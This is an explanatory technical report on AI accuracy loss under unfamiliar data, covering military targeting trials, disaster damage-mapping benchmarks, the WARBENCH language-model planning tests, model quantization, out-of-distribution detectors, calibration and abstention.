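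Most of these algorithms ran on servers with people checking the output, and a drone that has lost its radio link has access to neither. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition on board autonomous drones had not been successful. She attributed this partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so the poor results do not purely reflect a loss of accuracy on new data.

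*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a smaller trial that the US Air Force ran in the early 2020s. An experimental program learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%.

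The trial shows little about what caused the gap between 25% and 90%. It changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all at once, and any of these could have caused most of the gap. Simpson gave no number for the program's original accuracy or for the size of the test. His remark does show that a service's stated confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls sharply, so a team cannot treat high confidence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

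### Damage maps after a new disaster

Civilian researchers publish much more about their methods. In the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, teams competed to identify individual buildings in satellite images and classify the damage to each. During development, teams checked their models against held-out images from familiar disasters. The organisers then tested the models on two disasters that no team had seen.

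*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) reports that every team's score fell sharply. The leaders from the development phase lost between 70% and 86% of their scores. The model that had come first on familiar disasters fell from 0.513 to 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores are mean average precision, not accuracy percentages. The measure is demanding because a model generally has to locate each building well and also classify it correctly.

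New disasters explain only part of the drop. Teams could submit up to 20 times a day against the same held-out images, and keeping the best result inflates the score even if the model has not improved. The two final disasters may also have been unusually hard. The second-placed team ran a check that largely avoids the inflation from repeated submissions. Its model scored 0.267 on an ordinary split of the training data but 0.148 when a whole disaster was held out, a loss of 44%. That may be a better estimate of how much accuracy a carefully chosen model loses on an unfamiliar disaster, although it comes from only one team.

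CLARKE, the Texas A&M damage-mapping system, did better in the May 2026 exercise across Florida and Missouri. Manzini and colleagues report a micro F1 score of 0.834 over the eight missions that captured buildings. This score equals accuracy when every building gets exactly one label, so the model was right about roughly five buildings in six. Among other mistakes, it mislabeled some buildings in unusual light and marked one large undamaged building "un-classified".

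But this was an exercise, with no real disaster to photograph, so the test could not cover the full range of damage classes. If almost every building is intact, a program that labels every building "no damage" will also score well. The result is good evidence that CLARKE does not report much false damage in a new place, but weak evidence that it would detect real damage there.

*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes how CLARKE's developers used an earlier version of it on 222 buildings after Hurricane Debby and 193 after Hurricane Helene, both in Florida in 2024. The resolution of the drone imagery varied from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres per pixel, which contributed to worse performance. A roof tile 30 centimetres wide spans about 18 pixels at the finest resolution and about one at the coarsest.

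A related model labelled damaged roads after the same hurricanes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) calls the model's usefulness there strong evidence that it generalises, but this claim rests on a qualitative assessment and feedback from practitioners. They immediately inspected roads the model marked as damaged and largely ignored those it marked as clear. They would therefore have caught its false alarms but seldom the damage it missed, so they could easily have overestimated its accuracy.

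All these civilian figures concern damage after disasters, so they may not apply to other uses, such as a medical model in a new clinic, where the images are more standardised but the patients differ.

### When reports are missing or contradict each other

Many newer services use large language models, which read text and write answers in ordinary language. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how missing and contradictory information affects such models. It used 136 military scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places replaced by generic labels. The researchers discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised.

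In each scenario, the model plays a commander and writes a plan. In one, rebels hold a six-storey building that overlooks the only supply road. A maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people is behind the building, across a shared courtyard. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a fluent plan that forbade tanks from shelling the building, but it also ordered snipers to shoot at fuel cans on rebel trucks. Li and colleagues point out that some of those trucks were in the courtyard, so the fire could have killed the people the plan was supposed to protect.

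Decision quality is a score out of ten, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A plan can earn three points for its choice of targets, three for its use of forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. The compliance score is the share of occasions on which the laws of war restricted the choice and the model's recommendation was lawful. With complete information, the nine models scored as follows:

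| Model | Decision quality | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.70 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 38.5% | 0.7% |
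| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Several of the decision-quality figures, including those for DeepSeek and Llama 4, are averages of Li and colleagues' scores for different types of scenario. The last three models are small enough to run on a laptop, while the others ran in data centres.

Li and colleagues then deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences in each scenario. The decision quality of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% of the sentences deleted, to 0.74 with 40% and to 0.52 with 60%. In a separate test, they replaced the same shares of the information with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Replacing 40% lowered Claude's score to 0.48, below its score with 60% of the sentences deleted, and lowered Llama 3.2's from 0.17 to 0.06.

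The written answers suggest why. When much of the information was missing, the models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. If the terrain and the location of civilians were missing but the troop numbers remained, they often based a plan on little more than a comparison of those numbers. Given conflicting reports, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. A relief team would then get a confident assessment based on whichever of two conflicting photographs the model happened to use, with no mention of the conflict.

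Some of the drop in accuracy must come from the missing information itself, because neither a model nor a commander can choose the right target when the sentence describing it is gone. Li and colleagues report no human scores under the same conditions, so we cannot tell how much. The models' failure to mention the gaps is a clearer fault, because it is possible to notice that a report is incomplete without knowing what is missing.

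Another weakness of the scoring is that three of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also acted as the judges. The first two took the top two places, and DeepSeek led the three large open models. Military law experts wrote the checklists that the judges applied. On a sample of 27 scenarios, five models, including all three judges, agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average when using these checklists, compared with 71% without them. This check covered legal verdicts, so it is weaker evidence that the judges scored decision quality reliably. Favouritism might explain a gap of a few points between two leading models, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.22. It also doesn't easily explain why Claude's score fell by almost half when the same judges marked it.

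WARBENCH provides only indirect evidence about unfamiliar subject matter. Claude scored 0.93 on conventional wars between states and 0.75 on "hybrid" conflicts, and the other models showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues suspect that training texts cover conventional wars better. That is plausible, but hybrid conflicts are also more ambiguous, so the gap might exist even for a model trained on equal amounts of text about both.

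The rankings are already old. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since. Two of the small models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Mini, date from 2024, but age does not fully explain their poor results, because Qwen3.5-4B was new at the time and did about as badly.

### Fitting a model onto a laptop

A disconnected team cannot use a model that runs in a data centre, so the scores of small models matter most to it. The team may also need to quantize the model, which means storing its internal numbers at lower precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. A model with four billion of these numbers takes up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus some overhead.

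Li and colleagues ran the three small models at each precision on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. Each cell gives decision quality, then legal compliance:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22; 35.0% | 0.18; 23.5% | 0.12; 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19; 38.5% | 0.18; 27.0% | 0.15; 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17; 31.0% | 0.15; 19.0% | 0.10; 7.5% |

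Compliance drops by about 12 percentage points at each compression step, so lawful behaviour is already damaged at eight bits, before the cliff that Li and colleagues describe at four. Decision quality does fall faster at the second step. At four bits, the models lose between a fifth and just under half of their decision quality, but more than three-fifths of their compliance. A developer who checked only plan quality after compressing Qwen3.5-4B to eight bits would see a change of 0.01 and could miss an 11.5-point fall in compliance.

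In return, the models took about 35% less time to answer. They still needed 17 to 20 seconds on average, and fewer than 15% of their answers arrived within the five seconds that Li and colleagues set as a tactical limit.

All three models performed poorly even before compression, so these results do not show that four-bit storage ruins a good model. Moving from a large model to a small one reduced decision quality far more than compressing from 16 bits to four. Decision quality was 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.22 for Phi-3 Mini, and compressing Phi-3 Mini to four bits lowered it by another 0.10. The large models differ from the small ones in more than size, so this comparison is rough, but choosing the right model probably matters more than keeping it at full precision.

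WARBENCH also does not show whether quantization does more harm on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, because it averages the quantized scores over all 136 scenarios. Rounding shifts a model's output slightly, so it changes the answer only if two answers were nearly tied. Unfamiliar inputs may produce more near-ties, which is some reason to expect more harm. However, the Air Force program was very confident when it was wrong, so its errors were probably not near-ties. A team can check this before it leaves by running the full and compressed versions on photographs from a disaster that neither was trained on and counting how often their answers differ.

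### A local model that matched GPT-5

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for a model that runs on a laptop. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the model. They started with gpt-oss-20b, a publicly downloadable OpenAI model with about 20 billion internal numbers, and trained it further on 1.6 million question-and-answer records derived from military documents and websites. They then compared the trained model with GPT-5, which was among the best models available at the time and runs only in data centres.

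The comparison used four sets of questions: 180 on infantry and other combat roles, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. Another language model graded the answers. Both contestants ran at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers. FitzGerald and colleagues give all error rates relative to GPT-5 at medium effort. Converted to compare the two models at the same effort, EdgeRunner's error rate differed from GPT-5's as follows, with an asterisk on differences that are statistically significant:

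| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | −5% | −27% | −35%* |
| Combat medic | −8% | +32% | +69%* |
| Cyber operations | +24% | +39% | −9% |
| General military | +5%* | −5%* | −5%* |

EdgeRunner did significantly better in three comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven count as ties, which means only that the test found no significant difference. In one of these, the cyber test at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors, but there were so few questions that the difference could easily be chance. The abstract's claim that EdgeRunner "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 with at least 95% statistical significance is too strong for such ties, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that none exists. The 5,000-question set supports a claim of rough parity much better, since its margins are narrow and no difference exceeds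 6%.

The company keeps the questions and absolute scores secret for national security reasons, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 69% more errors means that the error rate rises from 1% to 1.7% or from 20% to 34%, a difference that would matter to a medic.

The test questions were also fairly close to the training material. For three of the four sets, the company used AI to help write the questions, mostly with a version of the pipeline that had generated its training data. It gave the pipeline different instructions, removed close duplicates, and had army officers check the results. All three of EdgeRunner's wins came on these sets. A former army cyber expert wrote the fourth set, on cyber operations, from scratch, and there was no significant difference on it. So the parity result mostly measures accuracy on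 new questions from a familiar population, which is also what the relief team's 92% measures.

This largely explains how the WARBENCH and EdgeRunner results can both be true. EdgeRunner answered questions whose answers appear in official doctrine, and it had trained extensively on such doctrine. WARBENCH tested general-purpose models about a fifth of EdgeRunner's size on producing original plans under conflicting demands. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test EdgeRunner with missing or contradictory information, so their work cannot show how it would cope with either. Li and colleagues did not test EdgeRunner, but running it on their scenarios would show how far its parity with large models extends beyond questions that doctrine answers.

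EdgeRunner also shows that a model stored at four bits can perform well. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with most of its numbers stored at four bits, and FitzGerald and colleagues converted their model back to that format after training. In this form, 20 billion numbers take up a little over 10 gigabytes, so the WARBENCH laptop could probably have held a model of that size. However, the model would be slower on weaker machines. The average answer in these tests was roughly 2,600 tokens, or word fragments, including the reasoning. At the speeds measured for the original gpt-oss-20b, an answer of that length takes about 28 seconds on a high-end MacBook Pro and nearly two minutes on a MacBook Air.

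### What predicts a large loss

Test scores can be a poor guide for choosing between services. In the BRIGHT Challenge, the correlation between the teams' ranking on familiar disasters and their ranking on new ones was only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

A more powerful model can even do worse on unfamiliar data. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) compared ways of finding damaged buildings in free European satellite imagery. ChangeMamba, an advanced neural network, did best when the test images came from the same disasters as the training images, but a simpler two-step method did better on images from new disasters. According to the paper, the network had memorised details of particular places and events, which the simpler method had less capacity to do. Large language models had the advantage in WARBENCH, but they had trained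 on far broader data. Extra capacity therefore seems to be a risk mainly when the training data cover few events.

*Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) shows what a model might learn to detect instead of damage. The paper examined large models that turn satellite images into numerical summaries, which other software then uses to judge the damage in each small patch of land. Simple facts such as the number of buildings in a patch could predict damage on their own, and pairing each "after" image with the correct "before" image gave only a modest benefit. Suppose a hurricane in the archive destroyed mostly crowded neighbourhoods. A model could then score well on a random test split by treating crowded patches as damaged, but fail after an earthquake that struck farms.

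Variety in the training data seems to help. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) trained models either on xBD, a diverse collection of satellite images, or on images of flooding in Pakistan alone, and tested each on other collections. Scores dropped significantly in both cases, but the models trained only on Pakistan transferred less well. The two collections also differ in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits what happened when Maven's desert-trained algorithms were used in the jungle. A large amount of data may not be enough on its own. Manson told The Wire China that the US military had collected an enormous amount of imagery to recognise Chinese ships, but that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, even a drop of ocean spray could interfere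 with tracking.

How large a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much accuracy will be lost. A person who can recognise a missile from the side will usually recognise it from above, but the new data were a drastic change for the Air Force program. It is more useful to list the physical differences between the training data and the field, such as the sensor, viewing angle, image resolution, background and season, and to ask the developers whether the training data varied in each respect.

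The most informative number to request is the score on whole disasters or sites that the developers kept out of training, preferably one for each site. The BRIGHT team that ran this test learned before the final round that its score might fall by almost half, while many of its rivals were surprised. Its loss could still have been larger, because the test covers only the kinds of change in the archive. If no site in the archive has snow, for example, the test will not show how the model does in snow.

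## Can a service tell when its data are unfamiliar?

Software that runs on a laptop can often detect an input that looks very unlike the training data. It is less reliable when the differences are subtle, and it can't detect from the inputs alone that the correct answers have changed, as they have in the masonry town. A warning of unfamiliar data also doesn't reliably indicate an error, because a model can be right about unfamiliar photographs and can make mistakes on familiar ones.

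### How a detector raises a warning

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score falls beyond a threshold. Three kinds of score are common.

**Top confidence** is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If a photograph has a logit of 3 for "undamaged" and 1 for "damaged", the probability of "undamaged" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88%. Low top confidence counts as a sign of unfamiliar data.

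**Distance from training features** uses the layer before that, where the network has reduced the photograph to a list of perhaps 512 numbers, its features. The developers record the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how features normally vary. For a new photograph with features φ, the score is the smallest value over all classes of

(φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which scales each gap by the feature's usual spread. A gap of six units counts as 9 on a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but as 1 on a feature with a standard deviation of 6. A simpler variant measures the distance to the nearest stored training examples.

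**Disagreement within an ensemble** requires several models trained separately for the same task. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) sets out the usual measure, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in bits. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that a photograph shows damage and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both models give 50%, the disagreement is zero, even though the photograph is probably ambiguous.

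The developers can set the threshold without any unfamiliar data. They score their 2,000 held-out photographs and choose a threshold that, say, 100 of them fall beyond. The detector will then raise false alarms on about 5% of familiar photographs. The share of unfamiliar photographs it catches depends on what those photographs show, so nobody can fix that share in advance.

### What each score costs on a small device

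Top confidence is almost free, because the model calculates it anyway. For an invented image model with 512 features and 50,000 training photographs, the scores would add roughly the following:

| Score | Extra storage | Extra computing per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Top confidence | One threshold | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 1 megabyte | A few small matrix calculations |
| Nearest training example | About 100 megabytes | Up to 50,000 comparisons |
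| Five-model ensemble | Four more copies of the model | Four more runs of a model |

Measured times follow a similar order. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that nearest-neighbour scoring and a refined Mahalanobis score took much longer than simpler methods. They used a data-centre graphics processor, so their times do not apply to a laptop.

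A laptop can probably run five copies of a small image model, though this takes extra time and battery. A microcontroller, the kind of chip found in a battery-powered sensor, often can't. In *TCUQ* (2025), which tested two such chips, ensembles ran out of memory on the smaller one during a basic image task. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a score for these chips that needs less memory and computation. Small add-ons predict the output of one layer of the network from the layer before it, and a large prediction error counts as a warning. The score is meant to catch damaged or unfamiliar inputs, which can disturb the inner layers while the final confidence remains high. It takes a few tens of kilobytes and a single run of the model.

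Gillis and Spadon reduce the computation an ensemble needs by giving one shared network several final layers. These layers may learn nearly the same function and so make nearly the same predictions. A training penalty that pushes the layers' internal outputs apart raised the variance of their predictions on a small image model from 0.05 to 9.3 thousandths. A full ensemble of separate networks reached 22.1 thousandths, so the shared network achieved a bit under half that variance with about the computation needed to run one network.

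### Why most flags can be false

Suppose the relief team takes 1,000 photographs, of which 50 show something that the archive lacks. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unfamiliar photographs | 45 | 5 |
| 950 familiar photographs | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. Familiar photographs outnumber unfamiliar ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false flags than there are unfamiliar photographs. If 500 of the photographs were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 450 true flags and 50 false ones, and 90% of its flags would be correct. The team doesn't know in advance how many of the photographs are unfamiliar.

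The total number of flags may be more informative than any single flag. If all 1,000 photographs were familiar, the detector would flag about 100 of them, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20. A total of 140 is therefore strong evidence that something has changed, even though two-thirds of the flags are false. This assumes that the photographs are independent, because forty pictures of one odd building could produce the same excess.

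### How good are current detectors?

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

Park and colleagues compared 13 existing scores on four standard image collections. Top confidence, one of the oldest and simplest, averaged 84.4%. The best of the others averaged 86.3%, and the best version of their own method reached 87.9%. The rankings also changed between collections, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a detector will suit another. A method called ASH came first on the largest collection, with 88.7%, and last on one of the smallest, with 77.4%. The Mahalanobis score reached 87.9% on that small collection but only 66.7% on the largest.

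Researchers call unfamiliar images "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they are very different. *AOE* (2026) reports that top confidence has an AUROC of 88.0% on near images and 90.7% on far ones for a model with ten classes. With 100 classes, the figures are 80.3% and 77.8%, so images that look more unfamiliar to a person are not always easier to detect. Adding a much larger model can raise scores considerably. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports 99.6% on far images for a detector that uses a language model able to process pictures. A team working offline could use this detector only if its hardware could run such a model.

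The invented detector in the previous example is better than most of these. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar photographs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the unfamiliar ones at a false-alarm rate of 10% corresponds to an AUROC of about 96%. A detector with an AUROC of 88% and the same false-alarm rate would catch about 65% of the unfamiliar photographs. The team would get 32 true flags and 95 false ones, and the detector would miss 18 unfamiliar photographs.

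Mistakes in a benchmark can also distort these numbers. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the model had been trained on them, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the score rose to 0.911.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

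A model can do well on unfamiliar data, as CLARKE surprisingly did in Missouri, and every model makes some errors on familiar data. Suppose the earthquake model labels 92% of the 950 familiar photographs correctly and 80% of the 50 unfamiliar ones. It makes 76 errors on the familiar photographs and 10 on the unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar photographs would miss 76 of the 86 errors, and 40 of the 50 photographs it flagged would have correct labels.

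*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that a model trained only to tell familiar classes apart has no reason to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. Distance scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which label to give, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different population.

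In one test of the Mahalanobis distance score, a network that had learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Confidence was sometimes low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Some familiar photographs contain several objects, so the model's confidence in any one label is rightly low. Confidence-type scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Some unfamiliar images, such as striped textures, produced confidence as high as familiar images did. Across 14 image models, when the threshold on these scores was set to accept 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones also passed on average.

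The rate was even higher in a test on text, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. The detector accepted over 90% of examples from two other collections as familiar. But one of those collections, SNLI, uses the same kind of question as the training data, so the model may well have answered many of its examples correctly. Accepting those examples would do no harm, so the criticism depends heavily on what the detector is for.

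Li, Lu and colleagues also examine the usual remedies:

- **Ensembles and related methods.** These measure doubt about which model is right, and that doubt shrinks as familiar training data accumulate, whatever inputs turn up later. In a small experiment with a related statistical method, more training data made detection worse. A model with a modest archive is far from the limit where all such doubt disappears, so an ensemble may still help it.
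- **Training on examples of unfamiliar data.** The developers teach the model to be unsure about a collection of outliers. This improved detection on most tests of new classes, but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar classes. A relief team would probably prefer a model that copes with adobe to one that has learned to doubt it.
- **An "anything else" class.** A model learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble the familiar classes more closely.
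- **Bigger models.** These learn more features and generally detect better. Even with the largest one tested, a simple classifier that had seen both kinds of image still fell more than five points short of perfect on a hard set.

Balachandran's results support the criticism. Across 19 corrected tests, a classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar class separated it well, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector built from familiar data alone matched that performance. The model contained the information needed to separate the class, but familiar data were not enough to locate it.

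The main defence of detectors is practical. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), written before this criticism, argues that they work reasonably well on many benchmarks, perhaps because real data have helpful properties that worst-case theory ignores. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that some detectors achieve reasonable results. The remaining disagreement is about how often conditions in the field resemble the benchmarks on which detectors do well. A detector that catches 65% of strange photographs can be worth running, as long as nobody treats the lack of a warning as evidence that a photograph is safe.

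### When is detection possible at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied detectors trained only on familiar data. They call detection learnable if a single training method succeeds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar populations under consideration. A method succeeds if its detector's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of the same kind could reach as the number of familiar examples grows. They proved that no method succeeds for all possible combinations.

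Overlap between the populations is one reason. Suppose a detector can sort clear photographs perfectly, but hazy ones look the same whichever population they come from. Haze affects 20% of familiar photographs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. The developers must decide whether to flag hazy photographs:

| Share of field photographs that are unfamiliar | Errors if the detector flags all hazy ones | Errors if it flags none |
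|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |

The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar photographs will be, and familiar data contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable for many kinds of model even if no input could come from both populations. They also found cases where it can be learned, including images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images. They advise designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting a universal one, which fits the way Park and colleagues' rankings changed between collections. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to AUROC, so switching to that measure of success does not avoid the problem.

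Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the number of training examples grows. If the familiar data also lie within a region of known maximum size, the developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Without a minimum gap or some other restriction, detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

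This is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector with a principled threshold. For photographs, someone has to choose a distance measure that produces the gap, and the gap also has to hold for buildings nobody has photographed yet. There is no gap in the masonry town, because the distance there is zero.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A team may want an estimate of accuracy for the whole town instead of a flag on each photograph. Garg and colleagues' method for this, called Average Thresholded Confidence, has three steps:

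1. Run the model on the 2,000 labelled test photographs and record its top confidence for each. The model gets 8% of them wrong.
2. Find the threshold that leaves 8% of these photographs, or 160, below it.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled field photographs and count how many fall below the same threshold. If 20% do, the predicted accuracy is 80%.

The method requires only that the share of photographs below the threshold match the error rate, both in the archive and in the field. The 160 photographs below the threshold need not be the same 160 that the model got wrong. The method can run on any laptop, since it needs only one stored number and some counting. With 1,000 field photographs, the margin of error from chance is only about 2.5 percentage points.

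The larger risk is that the two shares stop matching. Garg and colleagues found an average gap between estimated and true accuracy of 0.4 to 5.8 points on most of their image and text collections, and 7.1 points on online comments. When the field data contained new subtypes of a known class, the gap grew to between 6.6 and 18.3 points. Adobe houses are such a subtype for a model trained only on timber and brick houses. The method still outperformed its competitors on these tests, but an estimate of 80% with a typical error of 18 points is of little use for planning.

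In both the plaster town and the masonry town, 8% of the photographs fall below the threshold, so the method predicts 92% accuracy for each, but the true accuracy in the masonry town is 65%.

### Why stated confidence stops matching accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To measure this, developers group answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers, to get the expected calibration error. Suppose 600 answers have an average confidence of 95% and are right 93% of the time, while 400 have an average confidence of 75% and are right 65% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

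Neural networks are often overconfident, and the standard correction is temperature scaling. Developers divide every logit by one number, T, which they choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With T = 2, logits of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, so the model gives the same answer but its confidence falls from 88% to 73%.

But T corrects the overconfidence that the developers saw in the archive, which may be much smaller than the overconfidence in the field. Garg and colleagues' comparison of average confidence with true accuracy on shifted data gives a rough check. On satellite images, the two differed by 33.5 points before temperature scaling and 12.8 points after it. On one collection with new subtypes, scaling reduced the gap from 44.0 points to 26.3. Scaling helped, but gaps this large could still mislead anyone who read the confidence as a probability. Overconfidence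 on some images can also cancel underconfidence on others in these averages, so the gaps at individual confidence levels may be larger.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions can improve calibration too. In Gillis and Spadon's test on familiar images, a full ensemble had a calibration error of 3.5 points, compared with 9.0 for their version that needs less computation. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also found an ensemble better calibrated than a single model, but notes that repeated runs are a drawback on small devices.

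No correction that uses only the photographs can work for both the plaster town and the masonry town, because the same label on a cracked façade should get 95% confidence in one and 5% in the other.

### Declining to answer

Abstention means that the service declines to answer and passes the case to a person or a simpler method. The service answers fewer cases in the hope that its errors will fall by a larger proportion.

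If the service's confidence is calibrated, the team can calculate the level below which it should abstain. Suppose an engineer needs three minutes to check a photograph, and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking saves time on average when the chance of error is more than 3 in 60, or 5%, so the service should abstain whenever its confidence is below 95%. But if stated confidence is 13 points too high, an answer with 95% confidence is right only 82% of the time. Accepting that answer unchecked wastes nearly 11 minutes on average, so the service should have passed it to the engineer.

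Abstention works only if the wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Suppose the service is very confident about the 300 cracked façades and abstains on the 200 least confident of the other 700 photographs, which include 50 of its errors:

| | Photographs answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster town, no abstention | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Plaster town, with abstention | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
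| Masonry town, no abstention | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |
| Masonry town, with abstention | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |

The engineer spends ten hours on the 200 photographs in either town. In the plaster town, this more than halves the error rate among the remaining answers. In the masonry town, it removes 50 errors, but the error rate among the remaining answers rises because the service sends the engineer mostly photographs it would have labelled correctly and keeps the cracked façades. Checking a few confident answers at random would expose this problem, but checking only the doubtful ones would not.

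### A shipboard monitor

Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) combined most of these ideas in an early design, described in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*. They work for the US Navy and wanted a vision system that could track activity on aircraft carrier decks and keep learning at sea.

Several "expert" networks, trained on different data, classify each image. Each answer comes with trust scores, including the gap between the two highest class probabilities, the distance to the nearest training image, and whether similar training images have the same label. Another network, the manager, uses these scores to weigh the experts' answers. Its training must include examples on which it should reject every expert's answer, or it would never learn to do so.

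A separate detector compresses each image and then reconstructs it. It was trained only on familiar images, so a poor reconstruction suggests unfamiliar data. A performance monitor compares the trust scores with written requirements and reruns a stored test set to check whether the experts have lost earlier skills. Depending on the problem, it can alert the crew, request retraining or shut the system down. Live images have no labels, so the monitor can't measure accuracy on them and has to use trust scores instead.

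The team tested this design only on small pictures of handwritten digits, which they rotated to simulate change. Reconstruction errors grew as the digits turned further from the training angles. One expert, trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, was 100% accurate at 10 to 20 degrees and 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. A strict alarm for unfamiliar data would have gone off at 15 degrees, even though every answer there was right. When the data changed slowly, trust scores fell with accuracy and the monitor raised an alert. When the data changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference.

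These results show that the parts can work together on a simple problem, but not how often the monitor would give false alarms on a real deck, with its spray, glare and moving aircraft. Rotation is also an unusually convenient kind of change because its size is known exactly and it grows smoothly.

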